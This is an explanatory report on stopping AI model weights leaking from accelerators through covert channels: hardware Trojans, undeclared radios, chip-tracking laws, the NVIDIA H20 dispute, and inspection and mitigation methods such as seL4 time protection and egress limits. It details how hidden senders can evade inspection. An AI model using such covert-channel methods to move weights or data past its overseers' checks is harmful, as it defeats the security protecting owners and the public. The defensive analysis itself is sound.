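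The certifier needs to know what share of clean devices fail the test, which nobody can learn from one board. Suppose that one device in 10,000 contains a Trojan and that 3% of clean devices raise an alarm. An inspector would then investigate about 300 clean devices for each one with a Trojan, and the most thorough investigation destroys the chip. This ratio changes if a foundry has put the same Trojan in every chip of a design, since a laboratory could then compare many copies of the product. But a false alarm caused by a design flaw shared by every copy would lead the certifier to reject the entire product.

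### Radios that nobody declared

An owner can test only the radios they know about. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in an article carried by TechCentral, that US experts had taken apart Chinese-made solar inverters and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. (Inverters convert the panels' direct current into the alternating current that the grid uses.) The article cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. Reuters could not determine how many products the experts had examined.

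pv magazine stated in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) that it could not verify the claims. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), and asked for more details and credible named sources. The Reuters article does not establish that anyone used the devices, or why the manufacturers had installed them.

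An undeclared cellular radio could send out weights much faster than a covert channel inside Wi-Fi, and the attacker would not have to be nearby. But an inspector can find a separate radio by opening the device, and its transmissions are not mixed with permitted ones.

The US government has since acted against connected inverters, though on broader grounds. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment for sale in the United States, keeps a "Covered List" of products that national security agencies consider too risky. On 28 July 2026, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) added foreign-made inverters and advanced robots to the list. One stated reason is that foreign firms could use an inverter's remote connection to collect data and send it abroad. The FCC cannot authorise new models of listed products. DLA Piper's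 *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026) explains that companies may still sell, import and use models that the FCC had already approved.

On 20 August the FCC narrowed the entry to inverters that work in parallel with the electricity grid. It also broadened the definition of a connected inverter to include those with wired links such as Ethernet and those designed to accept a communication component, even if none is fitted. *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) reports that FCC commissioner Anna Gomez supports protecting American networks but has relayed companies' complaints about a "haphazard and chaotic" process.

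The wording about components that someone could add later would be useful in a certificate for AI devices, since an empty radio socket is a possible future channel. The rest of the rule offers weight owners little, because it sorts products mainly by where they are made and does not require anyone to search for undeclared transmitters. An inverter made in the United States counts as domestic if more than 65% of its component cost is domestic, so its communication chip could still come from abroad. The entry on robots is more relevant to weight theft, because a robot may well carry both a model and a radio, but it also relies on place of production.

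### Chips that report their location

Governments may also require AI chips to communicate in new ways. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal whether someone has illegally diverted them.

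The bill also allows facility inspections and company statements instead of a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The strictest option is a location ping. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated a delay-based method on NVIDIA's H100.

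The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. In July, Beijing objected to a plan to add it and two other measures on chip exports to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the plan needed,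 and describes the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The final requirement could therefore still avoid pings.

Faisal also reports that NVIDIA, without waiting for the law, will require companies outside the United States that rent out its accelerators to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. A weight owner who uses one of these companies would want to know what the software reports, how often, and to whom.

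Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks could give attackers new ways to compromise the systems that depend on them. In reply, Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* calls it a myth that the bill requires a backdoor, kill switch or spyware, and says the bill explicitly forbids these mechanisms. However, the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's functions, such as a kill switch. It does not forbid a manufacturer from adding one.

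Neither argument deals directly with covert channels. A location ping can leak data if its reply has room for some extra bits, even without a kill switch. Inspections would not create this risk, because the chip would send nothing. With pings, the chip's designer might supply both a hidden sender and the message that carries its data, and the law would prevent the weight owner from blocking that message.

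The danger of a covert channel depends on the size of the secret. Suppose a chip replies once an hour and can hide 256 bits in each reply. That averages 0.07 bits per second, slow enough that an evaluator could have ignored the channel under the old limits. Leaking 70 billion 8-bit weights at that rate would take one chip about 250,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 chips at least 25 years. But a single reply could carry an entire 256-bit encryption key.

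## How could an inspector find a channel that appears in no specification?

The search methods of the 1980s and 1990s all start from a description of the system, which does not include a hardware Trojan. An analyst could build a shared resource matrix from a chip maker's complete confidential specification and still have no row for the Trojan. To find it, an inspector has to check whether the design does anything beyond its specification and whether the manufactured chip contains anything beyond its design.

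### Where someone can alter a chip

A chip starts as a register-transfer-level (RTL) design, which describes its logic in a form similar to source code. The chip company usually writes some blocks of the design itself and licenses others from suppliers. Software converts the design into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, which gives the position of every transistor and wire. Most chip companies, including NVIDIA, send the layout to a foundry. The foundry turns it into masks, the patterns it uses to print the circuit onto silicon.

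Abdelazim and colleagues note that a Trojan can enter through the design software, a dishonest employee, a licensed block or the foundry. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) add that an attacker might intercept the layout file on its way to the foundry or break into the foundry's file storage. They think one person with access to the files could make a small change that would go unnoticed in normal production.

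The stage at which a Trojan is inserted determines which comparison can expose it. A Trojan in a licensed block is part of the RTL design, the layout and the chip, so a chip that matches its layout may still contain it. A Trojan added at the foundry exists only in the chip, so a review of the design will not find it.

Inspectors also differ in what they can examine. The chip's maker can provide the RTL design, though this is one of its most valuable secrets. A certification laboratory might instead have a reference chip known to be free of modifications, often called a golden chip. A customer normally has only the finished product.

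### Checking the design

An inspector who has the RTL design can use information-flow tracking, which follows secret data through a circuit much as the older tools followed it through a program. The inspector labels the memory that holds the weights as secret, and software then labels every signal that a secret signal can affect. An adder with one secret input produces a secret sum. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever either input is 0, so a secret bit on one input has no effect while the other input is 0. A precise tool does not pass the label on in that case. The inspector then checks which of the chip's outputs have the label. The model's answers should have it, but the usage meter, the error counts and the debug port should not.

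If the tool has covered every possible input, no logic in the design can carry the weights to an output without the label. This guarantee is similar to noninterference, and it covers Trojans that nobody suspected.

On an accelerator, however, the result has large exceptions. The inspector must let the labelled answers leave the chip, and a Trojan could hide extra bits in them. Even some designs without a Trojan save time by skipping weights that are zero, so the signal that marks the end of a job depends on the weights and is labelled too. The inspector then has to judge how much that signal could reveal.

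Physical effects are even harder to include. In the earlier matrix for two tenants, one path ran from the weights through the chip's power draw to the sensor log. The RTL design has no wire for power draw, so a tool would treat the power reading as new data from outside and miss the path.

Considering every input is also difficult for a design as large as an accelerator. Following the labels during a simulation takes less computation, but it covers only the simulated inputs. A Trojan that waits for a trigger, such as a particular sequence of data, could stay inactive throughout. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues conclude in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that checks on the RTL design can find flaws before a company pays for manufacturing, but that these checks scale poorly and generally cannot deal with combinations of attacks.

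Proof-carrying hardware shifts more of the work to the supplier. The buyer and supplier usually agree on properties that a block must have, for example that no debug output depends on the weight memory. The supplier delivers the block with a formal proof of those properties, and the buyer checks the proof by computer, which takes much less effort than writing it. Abdelazim and colleagues say the aim is to ensure that the hardware is equivalent to its specification, which leaves little room for hidden logic.

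The protection covers only the channels that the listed properties rule out. If nobody thought to require that a job's duration be independent of the weights, a block that leaks information about the weights through job duration can still come with a valid proof.

Other tools look for suspicious patterns or behaviour. Islam and colleagues describe a neural network trained to recognise Trojans in RTL designs, and a program that tests simulated processors for timing leaks using many automatically generated inputs. These tools can find flaws that nobody thought to specify, but a clean result from them proves much less than one from a complete flow analysis. Islam and colleagues also report that AI accelerators have no standard platform for security testing. Most research has focused on GPUs, with little on Google's TPUs or on chips built specifically for language models.

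### Testing a finished chip

An inspector without the design can feed a chip inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A real chip runs these logic tests much faster than a simulation does, although the inspector can observe less of what happens inside. But a Trojan's trigger can be too rare to hit by chance. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, trying every value at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A Trojan that is always active may also pass, since it can leak data through timing or power while every output remains correct.

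Power and timing fingerprints can expose some Trojans that never change the chip's output. The inspector runs the same tests on several reference chips and records their power use, delays, temperature or electromagnetic emanations. No two chips are identical, so these records define a normal range. The inspector then tests the suspect chip and investigates any reading outside the range.

Designers can also build sensors into the chip, such as ring oscillators. A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates that switches back and forth at a speed that depends partly on the local supply voltage. A nearby Trojan can change that speed slightly, even before it is triggered. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested a network of these sensors on 28-nanometre chips. The network correctly classified every device as clean or altered,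 but the altered devices all contained the same standard test Trojan.

*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes that a malicious manufacturer can alter the built-in sensors so that they do not react to the Trojan, and that fingerprints typically miss Trojans smaller than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the original design. Even at the ten-thousandth limit, a Trojan with fewer than a million transistors could escape notice on a chip with 10 billion, and the largest accelerators have many times more. Better measurements may have lowered the limit since 2015, but a hidden circuit that reads memory and varies an output could be much smaller than a million transistors.

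Fingerprints also require a reference chip, and it is hard to establish that a chip is clean without destroying it. An inspector could record the fingerprints of a small batch, take those chips apart, and keep the records if the chips turn out to be clean. Trusting an early sample without taking it apart would be risky, because if the foundry had put the same Trojan in every chip, the reference would contain it too and every later chip would match.

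An inspector can X-ray a chip without damaging it. MIRI notes that inspectors already look for counterfeit electronics by comparing the inside of a component with that of a known good one. X-ray images could reveal an extra chip inside a package or an undeclared part on a circuit board, but they are much less useful for finding altered transistors. According to Dorschel and colleagues, non-destructive methods either have too little resolution or need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays.

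### Taking a chip apart

The most direct way to find a change made at the foundry is to photograph the chip's circuits and compare them with the layout file. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Such chips consist mostly of standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each perform a simple logical function.

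One team introduced ten small differences between each chip and its layout file, as stand-ins for Trojans. In four places the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and in six it had a different cell from the one in the file. A second team looked for the differences by milling and etching away the back of each chip and photographing the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. Software checked the filler areas for logic cells and compared every other cell with a model of its type.

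| Generation | Cells checked | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The second team found 37 of the 40 differences among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms, few enough for people to check by hand. Dust or debris caused 161 of these. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, it can also hide real changes, because a single speck can cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

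Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the images to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and combined up to 50 copies of each cell type to remove noise. Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier team had missed. It also reduced the false alarms for these cells at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91. But at 65 nanometres, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because bright flaws in the images looked like vias.

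The reanalysis also found a problem that sharper images alone may not solve. At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells had identical via patterns but different functions, and the 90- and 40-nanometre chips each had one such pair. The cells in each pair were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. This kind of inspection would almost certainly miss a swap between them. The 2023 replacements were random, so finding them was probably easier than finding a skilled attacker's Trojan.

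Dorschel and colleagues designed, but did not manufacture, altered versions of a small open-source processor to show what such swaps could achieve. Swapping just two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges.

A covert sender would normally need more than two swapped cells. It has to read the weights and use them to vary some output, which probably means adding cells and wires, and the 2023 team found every added cell. But an attacker might use a tiny swap to disable an accelerator's memory protection, and an ordinary program could then read the weights and leak them covertly.

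Designers can prevent the invisible swaps by leaving certain types of cell out of the design. Excluding nine types from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert the excluded cells, but they would no longer look like anything in the original layout. The cells have to be excluded before manufacture, so this does not help with chips already in use.

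A foundry could also alter the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, and ordinary images might not show this. Specialised imaging can reveal some of these changes, but using it across a whole chip would be expensive. Dorschel and colleagues considered only cell swaps because they believe no practical defence exists against a foundry that can change anything. They also assumed the original design was clean.

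Puschner and colleagues say their method scales to large chips. That seems right for the software, which took between two and five hours per chip, but imaging could be a serious obstacle. The area they checked on the 28-nanometre chip was just under 1 square millimetre and took 36 hours to image. A large datacentre GPU covers about 800 square millimetres, so at the same pace one microscope would need nearly three and a half years. The GPU's smaller features would also require sharper images, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink.

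Inspectors could save time by examining only the most likely hiding places, as MIRI suggests, though MIRI is unsure whether destructive inspection ultimately favours the inspector or the attacker. Its proposal relies partly on deterrence, because a datacentre owner caught cheating on an international agreement would have a lot to lose. Deterrence would be weaker against someone who tampered with a chip at the foundry, since investigators might never learn who did it.

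### How many chips to inspect

Destroying a chip shows whether that chip was clean, so an owner has to rely on a sample to judge the rest. Suppose a fraction p of the chips contain a Trojan, and an inspector chooses n chips at random and always recognises an altered one. Each choice has a probability of 1 − p of being clean. The probability of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

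If 1% of the chips are altered, the chance that a random sample of n chips contains none of them is 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, 0.99^n must be no more than 0.05. That means n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the inspector needs 299 chips. The formula assumes a very large supply. In a fleet of 10,000, about 294 are enough, because the inspector never picks the same chip twice. Imaging those 294 chips, about 3% of the fleet, would take about a thousand years of microscope time at the pace estimated above.

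A clean result would be good evidence that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 chips contain a hidden sender. Under the earlier rule for setting limits, the owner of a trillion-weight model could then tolerate a leak rate of about 2,500 bits per second from each hidden sender, up from 25. But a clean result would not show that an encryption key is safe, because a single altered chip could leak it.

Real inspections also miss things. If an inspector recognises an altered chip with probability d, the formula becomes

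P = 1 − (1 − dp)^n.

When d is 0.5, matching the share of replaced cells found at 28 nanometres in 2023, the inspector needs 598 chips. That is enough only if the misses are independent. If a Trojan uses two cells that look identical, every inspection will miss it, no matter how many chips the inspector examines.

Sampling works best if the foundry has altered the masks, because every chip then contains the Trojan and one perfect inspection will find it. It is least effective when an attacker alters a single chip and delivers it to a chosen customer. Inspecting 299 of 10,000 chips would find that chip about 3% of the time, and a 95% chance would mean destroying 9,500 of them. Fingerprints suit this case better because the inspector can test every chip without damaging it and compare it with the rest of the batch, which is clean, although the Trojan has to be large enough to measure.

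The inspector must also choose the sample. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for allowing "periodic" on-site audits, because a company that can predict an inspection can move incriminating items first. Similarly, if a laboratory tests only the chips a manufacturer sends, the manufacturer can hold back any that contain the channel.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

A public dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to settle an accusation about a chip without inspection evidence. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator the company made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

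Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) reports that the Chinese regulator said it summoned NVIDIA because American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and because unnamed American AI experts had said NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. The regulator did not describe a test of an H20 or identify a suspicious circuit.

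Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips have backdoors that allow remote access or control. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer, argues that such features would be a gift to hackers. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with a government backdoor, in which researchers found serious flaws. The post recommends "independent validation" but does not name anyone who had independently examined the H20 chip. According to All About Industries, the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily* called for "convincing security evidence".

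The regulator had the easier case to prove, because it could have shown other experts a signal that disabled an H20 or made it report its location, and they could have repeated the test on their own chips. The lack of a public demonstration weakens the accusation but does not refute it, since a trigger can be very hard to find and a government might keep a discovery secret.

To prove its denial, NVIDIA would have had to give inspectors the RTL design and layout, let them choose chips for destructive imaging, and convince them that the inspection methods would catch a carefully hidden change. Demonstrating a chip that behaved normally would not have been enough. Such an inspection would have exposed valuable trade secrets to a foreign government. Even a truthful denial would cover only what NVIDIA knew, and a foundry could have altered the chips without the company's knowledge. The denial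 was also about remote access and control, so it did not directly address a circuit that only leaks data.

Later evidence supports only part of the regulator's argument. If Congressman Bill Foster's account of his private talks with NVIDIA is right, the company can build a tracking feature, but this does not show that the H20 contains one. Newsroom America adds that NVIDIA's representatives never put their assurance in writing.

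Chinese authorities advised companies against using the H20, especially for government work, without waiting for proof. They had done so by 12 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In January 2026 China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy NVIDIA's more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report relayed by Washington Examiner. Reuters attributed the change to Beijing trying to balance its need for AI chips against support for domestic manufacturers.

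## How can a known channel be closed or slowed?

The dispute over NVIDIA's H20 was about whether the chip contained something hidden. An owner who closes the paths out of a chip does not have to settle that question, because a hidden sender cannot leak data without a path to a receiver. How to close a path depends on what kind it is. Programs can signal through shared hardware, a machine can hide data in the outputs its users want, and a circuit can emit physical signals.

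### Dividing what programs share

A program can signal through a shared resource only if its use of the resource affects another program. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, compare four ways of dividing a resource between security levels, with processor time as their main example:

- Static allocation gives each level fixed time slots. The processor stands idle if a level has no work during its slot, even when another level is waiting.
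- Dynamic allocation gives time to whichever level wants it. This wastes the least, but a secret program can signal by keeping the processor busy or leaving it idle.
- Delayed allocation lets a higher level borrow time that a lower level is not using. The lower level must be able to take the time back without learning that anyone had borrowed it, so it waits equally long whether or not the time was free.
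- Manual allocation changes the shares only on evidence that no untrusted program can influence, such as how many people have logged in at each level.

Only dynamic allocation creates a channel. Delayed allocation depends on a military policy that lets information flow upwards, but two companies renting the same accelerator must not learn anything about each other, so neither can borrow the other's share. Their shares have to be fixed or set by hand by an operator.

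How much efficiency is lost by dividing a resource between security levels depends on the resource. According to the National Computer Security Center, a Unix system can divide the names of its message queues by security level with no significant loss of speed. Dividing memory is less efficient, because some partitions stay half empty while others fill up. A bus cannot be split into separate parts for each program, but the system can divide its use over time by running programs at the same time only if they have the same security level. If every waiting program has a different level, all but one of the processors are idle.

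Some channels can be slowed without dividing the shared resource. Unix numbered new processes in order, so a program could tell whether another had just started one. This created a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. Choosing the numbers at random can make this rate negligible and adds almost no overhead.

### Clearing up between users

Programs that take turns on the same hardware still have a channel between them if the first leaves traces that the second can detect. A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. The second program can time its own reads to find out which of its data the first displaced from the cache.

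Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018, *Time Protection*) built a defence against this into seL4, a small operating system kernel. Every time the kernel switches between groups of programs that must not communicate, it clears the processor core's own caches and the records the core uses to predict a program's next steps. Clearing the larger caches that several cores share would take too long, so the kernel gives each group memory addresses that use a different part of those caches.

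The design also deals with some less obvious channels. The kernel's own code leaves traces in the caches, so each group gets its own copy of the kernel. Clearing a cache takes longer if the last program changed more of its contents, so the kernel always waits as long as the slowest clearing could take. A program could set a timer to interrupt the next program's turn, so the kernel delivers each group's interrupts only during that group's own turn.

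Ge and colleagues tested these measures on an Intel and an Arm processor. On the Intel chip, two programs with separate parts of the cache could still signal through the shared kernel at 395 bits per second. Each signal carried 0.79 bits, which fell to 0.0006 once each program had its own kernel. A channel through the core's main data cache fell from 4 bits per signal to a level the researchers could not distinguish from noise.

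One channel on the Intel chip stayed open, at about 0.05 bits per signal. The leak probably came from the prefetcher, a circuit that fetches data before a program requests it, because turning the prefetcher off nearly eliminated the leak. The chip had no instruction for clearing the information the prefetcher kept about earlier programs' activity, so the kernel could not close the channel without disabling the prefetcher.

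The performance loss was modest. When tested alongside an attacking program, one program on the Intel chip ran 5.5% slower with half the cache. A program on the Arm chip ran 2% faster because the attacker could no longer push its data out of the cache.

Chip designers can supply the missing instruction. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) describe one called fence.t in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. It resets all of a core's hidden state and takes at least a fixed time to run. Adding it to a simple open-source processor required 0.4% more silicon. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted it to a more complex processor that reorders its instructions, and measured a slowdown of 1.0%.

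GPUs have the same weakness, although none of these experiments used one. The GH200's migration counters, for example, can carry information from one job to the next. A reset instruction for an accelerator would have to clear those counters and every other record of past activity, including any the maker has not documented.

Clearing state also doesn't stop two programs from signaling to each other while both are running. Time protection assumes that only one group runs at a time, partly because programs on different cores could otherwise signal through the memory bus. Ge and colleagues thought the bus channel was probably impossible to close on the hardware of the day. Tenants of an accelerator could take turns on the whole chip, but each would have to keep its model in memory or reload it at every turn.

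### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is also the subject of one of the most thorough proofs about information flow in a working system. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a form of noninterference, and a computer checked the proof. The proof therefore avoids the old gap between specification and code. The work took about 51 person-months, and it relied on an earlier proof of the kernel's correctness that had taken about 25 person-years.

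The attempt to prove noninterference also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when its last reference disappears. A program that gave up its reference could therefore tell whether a program in another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues avoided this by requiring the system to keep a spare copy of each such reference where no program can reach it, so a program can never give up the last one.

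The proof covers storage channels but not timing channels. It also assumes a single processor and hardware that works as the formal model predicts. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that nobody may have tampered with the hardware, and that any device able to read and write memory without going through the processor must be well behaved and have a formally verified driver.

An accelerator is such a device, because it fetches prompts and weights from the server's memory by itself. The proof is therefore of little use for a server with a GPU unless the owner already trusts the GPU. Murray and colleagues hoped that hardware restricting which parts of memory a device can reach would eventually let them relax the assumption. That hardware would protect the rest of the server from the accelerator, but not the weights inside the accelerator.

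Buckley and colleagues have tried to extend the proof to timing. A program's running time depends on the order in which the processor reads memory, and nobody outside the manufacturer knows that order exactly for a modern processor. They therefore calculate the set of all addresses a program might touch and reason about every possible sequence of reads and writes within it. If that set stays inside the program's own partition, and the hardware meets a list of stated conditions, the timing leaks no information to other programs.

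By 2023 they had proved this for a model of the system, but only for a single core, and they had not finished reconnecting the proof to the main seL4 proofs. The most useful part for an accelerator may be the list of exactly what the chip maker's hardware must guarantee. A hardware Trojan would break such a guarantee, and the proof could not detect it.

### Spoiling the receiver's clock

Where programs have to share a bus, a designer can make it harder for the receiver to measure time. In the early 1990s, Hu, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation, developed a set of techniques called fuzzy time for a secure VAX kernel, for which the company was seeking an A1 rating.

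Under fuzzy time, the kernel holds back all events that a program could use to measure time, such as a disk's signal that it has finished an operation. It delivers them together at the next tick of a random clock, whose ticks average 20 milliseconds apart on the VAX. The receiver can then take about 50 readings a second instead of 1,000 or more. Each processor also has its own random clock, so the sender's ticks do not show when the receiver's readings start and end.

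Fuzzy time targeted a channel in which one processor slowed another's access to memory by flooding the bus with requests. According to Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, this channel could exceed 1,000 bits per second, and Hu reported that fuzzy time reduced it to less than 10. Fuzzy time used 5–6% of the processor's time.

Gray objected that the figure of 10 came from building an attack and timing it, which gives only a minimum. Hu's team believed that calculating the maximum was intractable, and Gray's own attempts also failed. To find the best code for just a tenth of a second, an analyst would have to assign a probability to each of 2^100 possible signals.

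Trostle (1993) analysed a simplified model of a fuzzy-time system and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second, or one bit per tick. This need not contradict Hu, because the model may describe a different way of signalling. But the prediction shows why an evaluator should not have certified the system at 10 bits per second.

Gray also pointed out that fuzzy time deprives legitimate programs of an accurate clock, which some of them need. It may also slow their responses, since every disk request and its reply must wait for a tick. He proposed an alternative called probabilistic partitioning, in which the bus has a secure and an insecure mode. Every 10 milliseconds, a random number generator chooses the mode for the next interval.

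This design lets programs keep accurate clocks, and an analyst can calculate the channel's remaining capacity. If the generator chooses the insecure mode one time in a hundred, the sender gets an average of one chance to signal per second. Choosing the secure mode every time closes the channel but causes the greatest slowdown.

Fuzzy time would probably work less well on a modern accelerator. A program can make its own clock by counting the operations it completes, and a chip with 132 compute units can dedicate one to counting. Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible to keep attackers from telling the time except in extremely constrained systems. Gray's approach looks more promising because it does not rely on hiding the time, but a chip maker would have to build it into every path that programs share.

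### A processor for each secret

Proctor and Neumann concluded that security levels should not share general-purpose processors. A shared processor would need to divide its time, memory, bus and kernel without dynamic allocation, and they doubted that a practical machine could do this. Fixed shares might work but would waste so much capacity that separate processors would be about as efficient. They also said that no designer had come close to building a multilevel kernel free of covert channels.

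In their preferred design, each processor handles one level, and processors at different levels exchange data only through much simpler devices, such as a specially designed disk drive. Nobody had built such a drive, and they admitted they were not certain it would work. Programs on the same processor could still signal to each other, but this would not matter because everyone who could receive the signal would be entitled to the information.

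They also rejected the idea that a slow leak is acceptable. In one example, a channel sends one bit about every 17 minutes, and a quarter of the bits are wrong. If the channel keeps repeating the answer to a yes-or-no question, a spy could be 99% sure of the answer after about five hours. This argument is strong when the secret is an encryption key, but weaker when it is the weights of a large model.

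The cost of separation depends on the size of the model. A large model fills whole accelerators anyway, but a customer whose model would fit in one of a GPU's seven partitions might have to pay for seven times as much hardware. Proctor and Neumann could point to rapidly falling processor prices, but MIRI assumes that a rack of current NVIDIA hardware costs $4 million, or about $55,000 for each of its 72 accelerators.

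Dedicated accelerators also sit idle when demand falls. An owner can reduce this waste by running several of its own models on the same chips, since any leak between them stays within the company. Renting out the chips overnight would save more money, but the owner would have to trust the chips to clear everything between users.

### Masking the outputs

Dedicating a machine removes other tenants who might pick up a leak, but the machine still has to send out answers. In military security terms, each answer is a downgrade, because a machine that holds secrets is releasing information to people who aren't allowed to see those secrets. Proctor and Neumann warned that a malicious program can hide other data in whatever the system downgrades. They concluded that no system can downgrade automatically and avoid every covert channel, and thought it reasonable to require a person to carry out some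 critical step. An AI service answers far too many requests for a person to do this for each one.

Lampson's rule of masking suggests an alternative that is easy to apply to a usage meter, which can show the hours the owner booked.

Sensor readings are harder to set in advance because an operator needs to know if a chip is overheating. The owner could show the operator only "normal" or "too hot", once an hour. That would carry at most one bit an hour, which is too slow to leak any model's weights, although a 256-bit key could still leak in 11 days.

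Nobody can write the model's answers in advance, so the owner has to mask them indirectly. One method is an egress limit, an enforced cap on how much data may leave the system. Because the weights are large, a cap can make them slow to steal. In May 2025 Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had introduced preliminary egress limits around the systems that hold its weights. It expected eventually to set them low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

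A cap on output has to leave room for legitimate answers, which add up to a lot of data on a popular service. If 10,000 accelerators each produce 1,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token, it takes them about seven hours to send out as many bytes as a trillion-weight model contains. A cap just above that rate would stop someone from copying the file in minutes, but it would barely slow a thief who could replace the whole output with stolen data. The owner therefore also has to limit how much of the permitted output can carry data other than the answers.

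Data could leak through the size and timing of messages, which encryption does not hide. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) removes this channel with a separate programmable device that handles all of a server's network traffic. The device sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals and fills them with dummy data when the server has nothing to send, so an observer sees the same traffic whatever the server is doing.

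IOValve is very close to what Lampson called enforcement, except that its supervisor runs on its own hardware. Lee and colleagues drew the boundary around the whole server, where the only intended way out is a network cable, and gave up on closing channels inside it. They also restricted the server's access to the device, since a program that could overload the device might disturb the steady stream of network traffic.

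The method slowed the tested jobs only slightly. Further training of two Llama 3 models took 2.1–4.1% longer, and the peak speed of answering questions in batches fell by 1.4%. But these jobs suit the method, because accelerators that work together exchange messages of nearly uniform size. A chat service has busy and quiet hours, so a fixed stream would have to be large enough for the busiest moment, or users would have to wait.

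IOValve also assumes that the cloud provider's hardware and physical security are trustworthy, and that nobody has added a second network card. The prototype used an NVIDIA network device, so an owner worried about Trojans in NVIDIA's accelerators would have reason to choose one from another supplier. Encryption does not help if the thief is a customer of the service, because customers are entitled to decrypt the answers.

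The contents of the answers need a separate check. A trusted machine with its own copy of the weights can run the same prompt through the declared model and compare the result with what the server sent. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, but the checker can reproduce those choices if it knows the random numbers used. Accelerators do not always round their calculations identically, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a thief could try to hide data within them.

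In a 2025 study of models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues measured how much information a thief could still hide. On a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen, their detector reduced this to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. The detector raised a false alarm in about one in 10,000 checks. If a much larger model behaved similarly, the seven-hour theft in the example above would take about two months.

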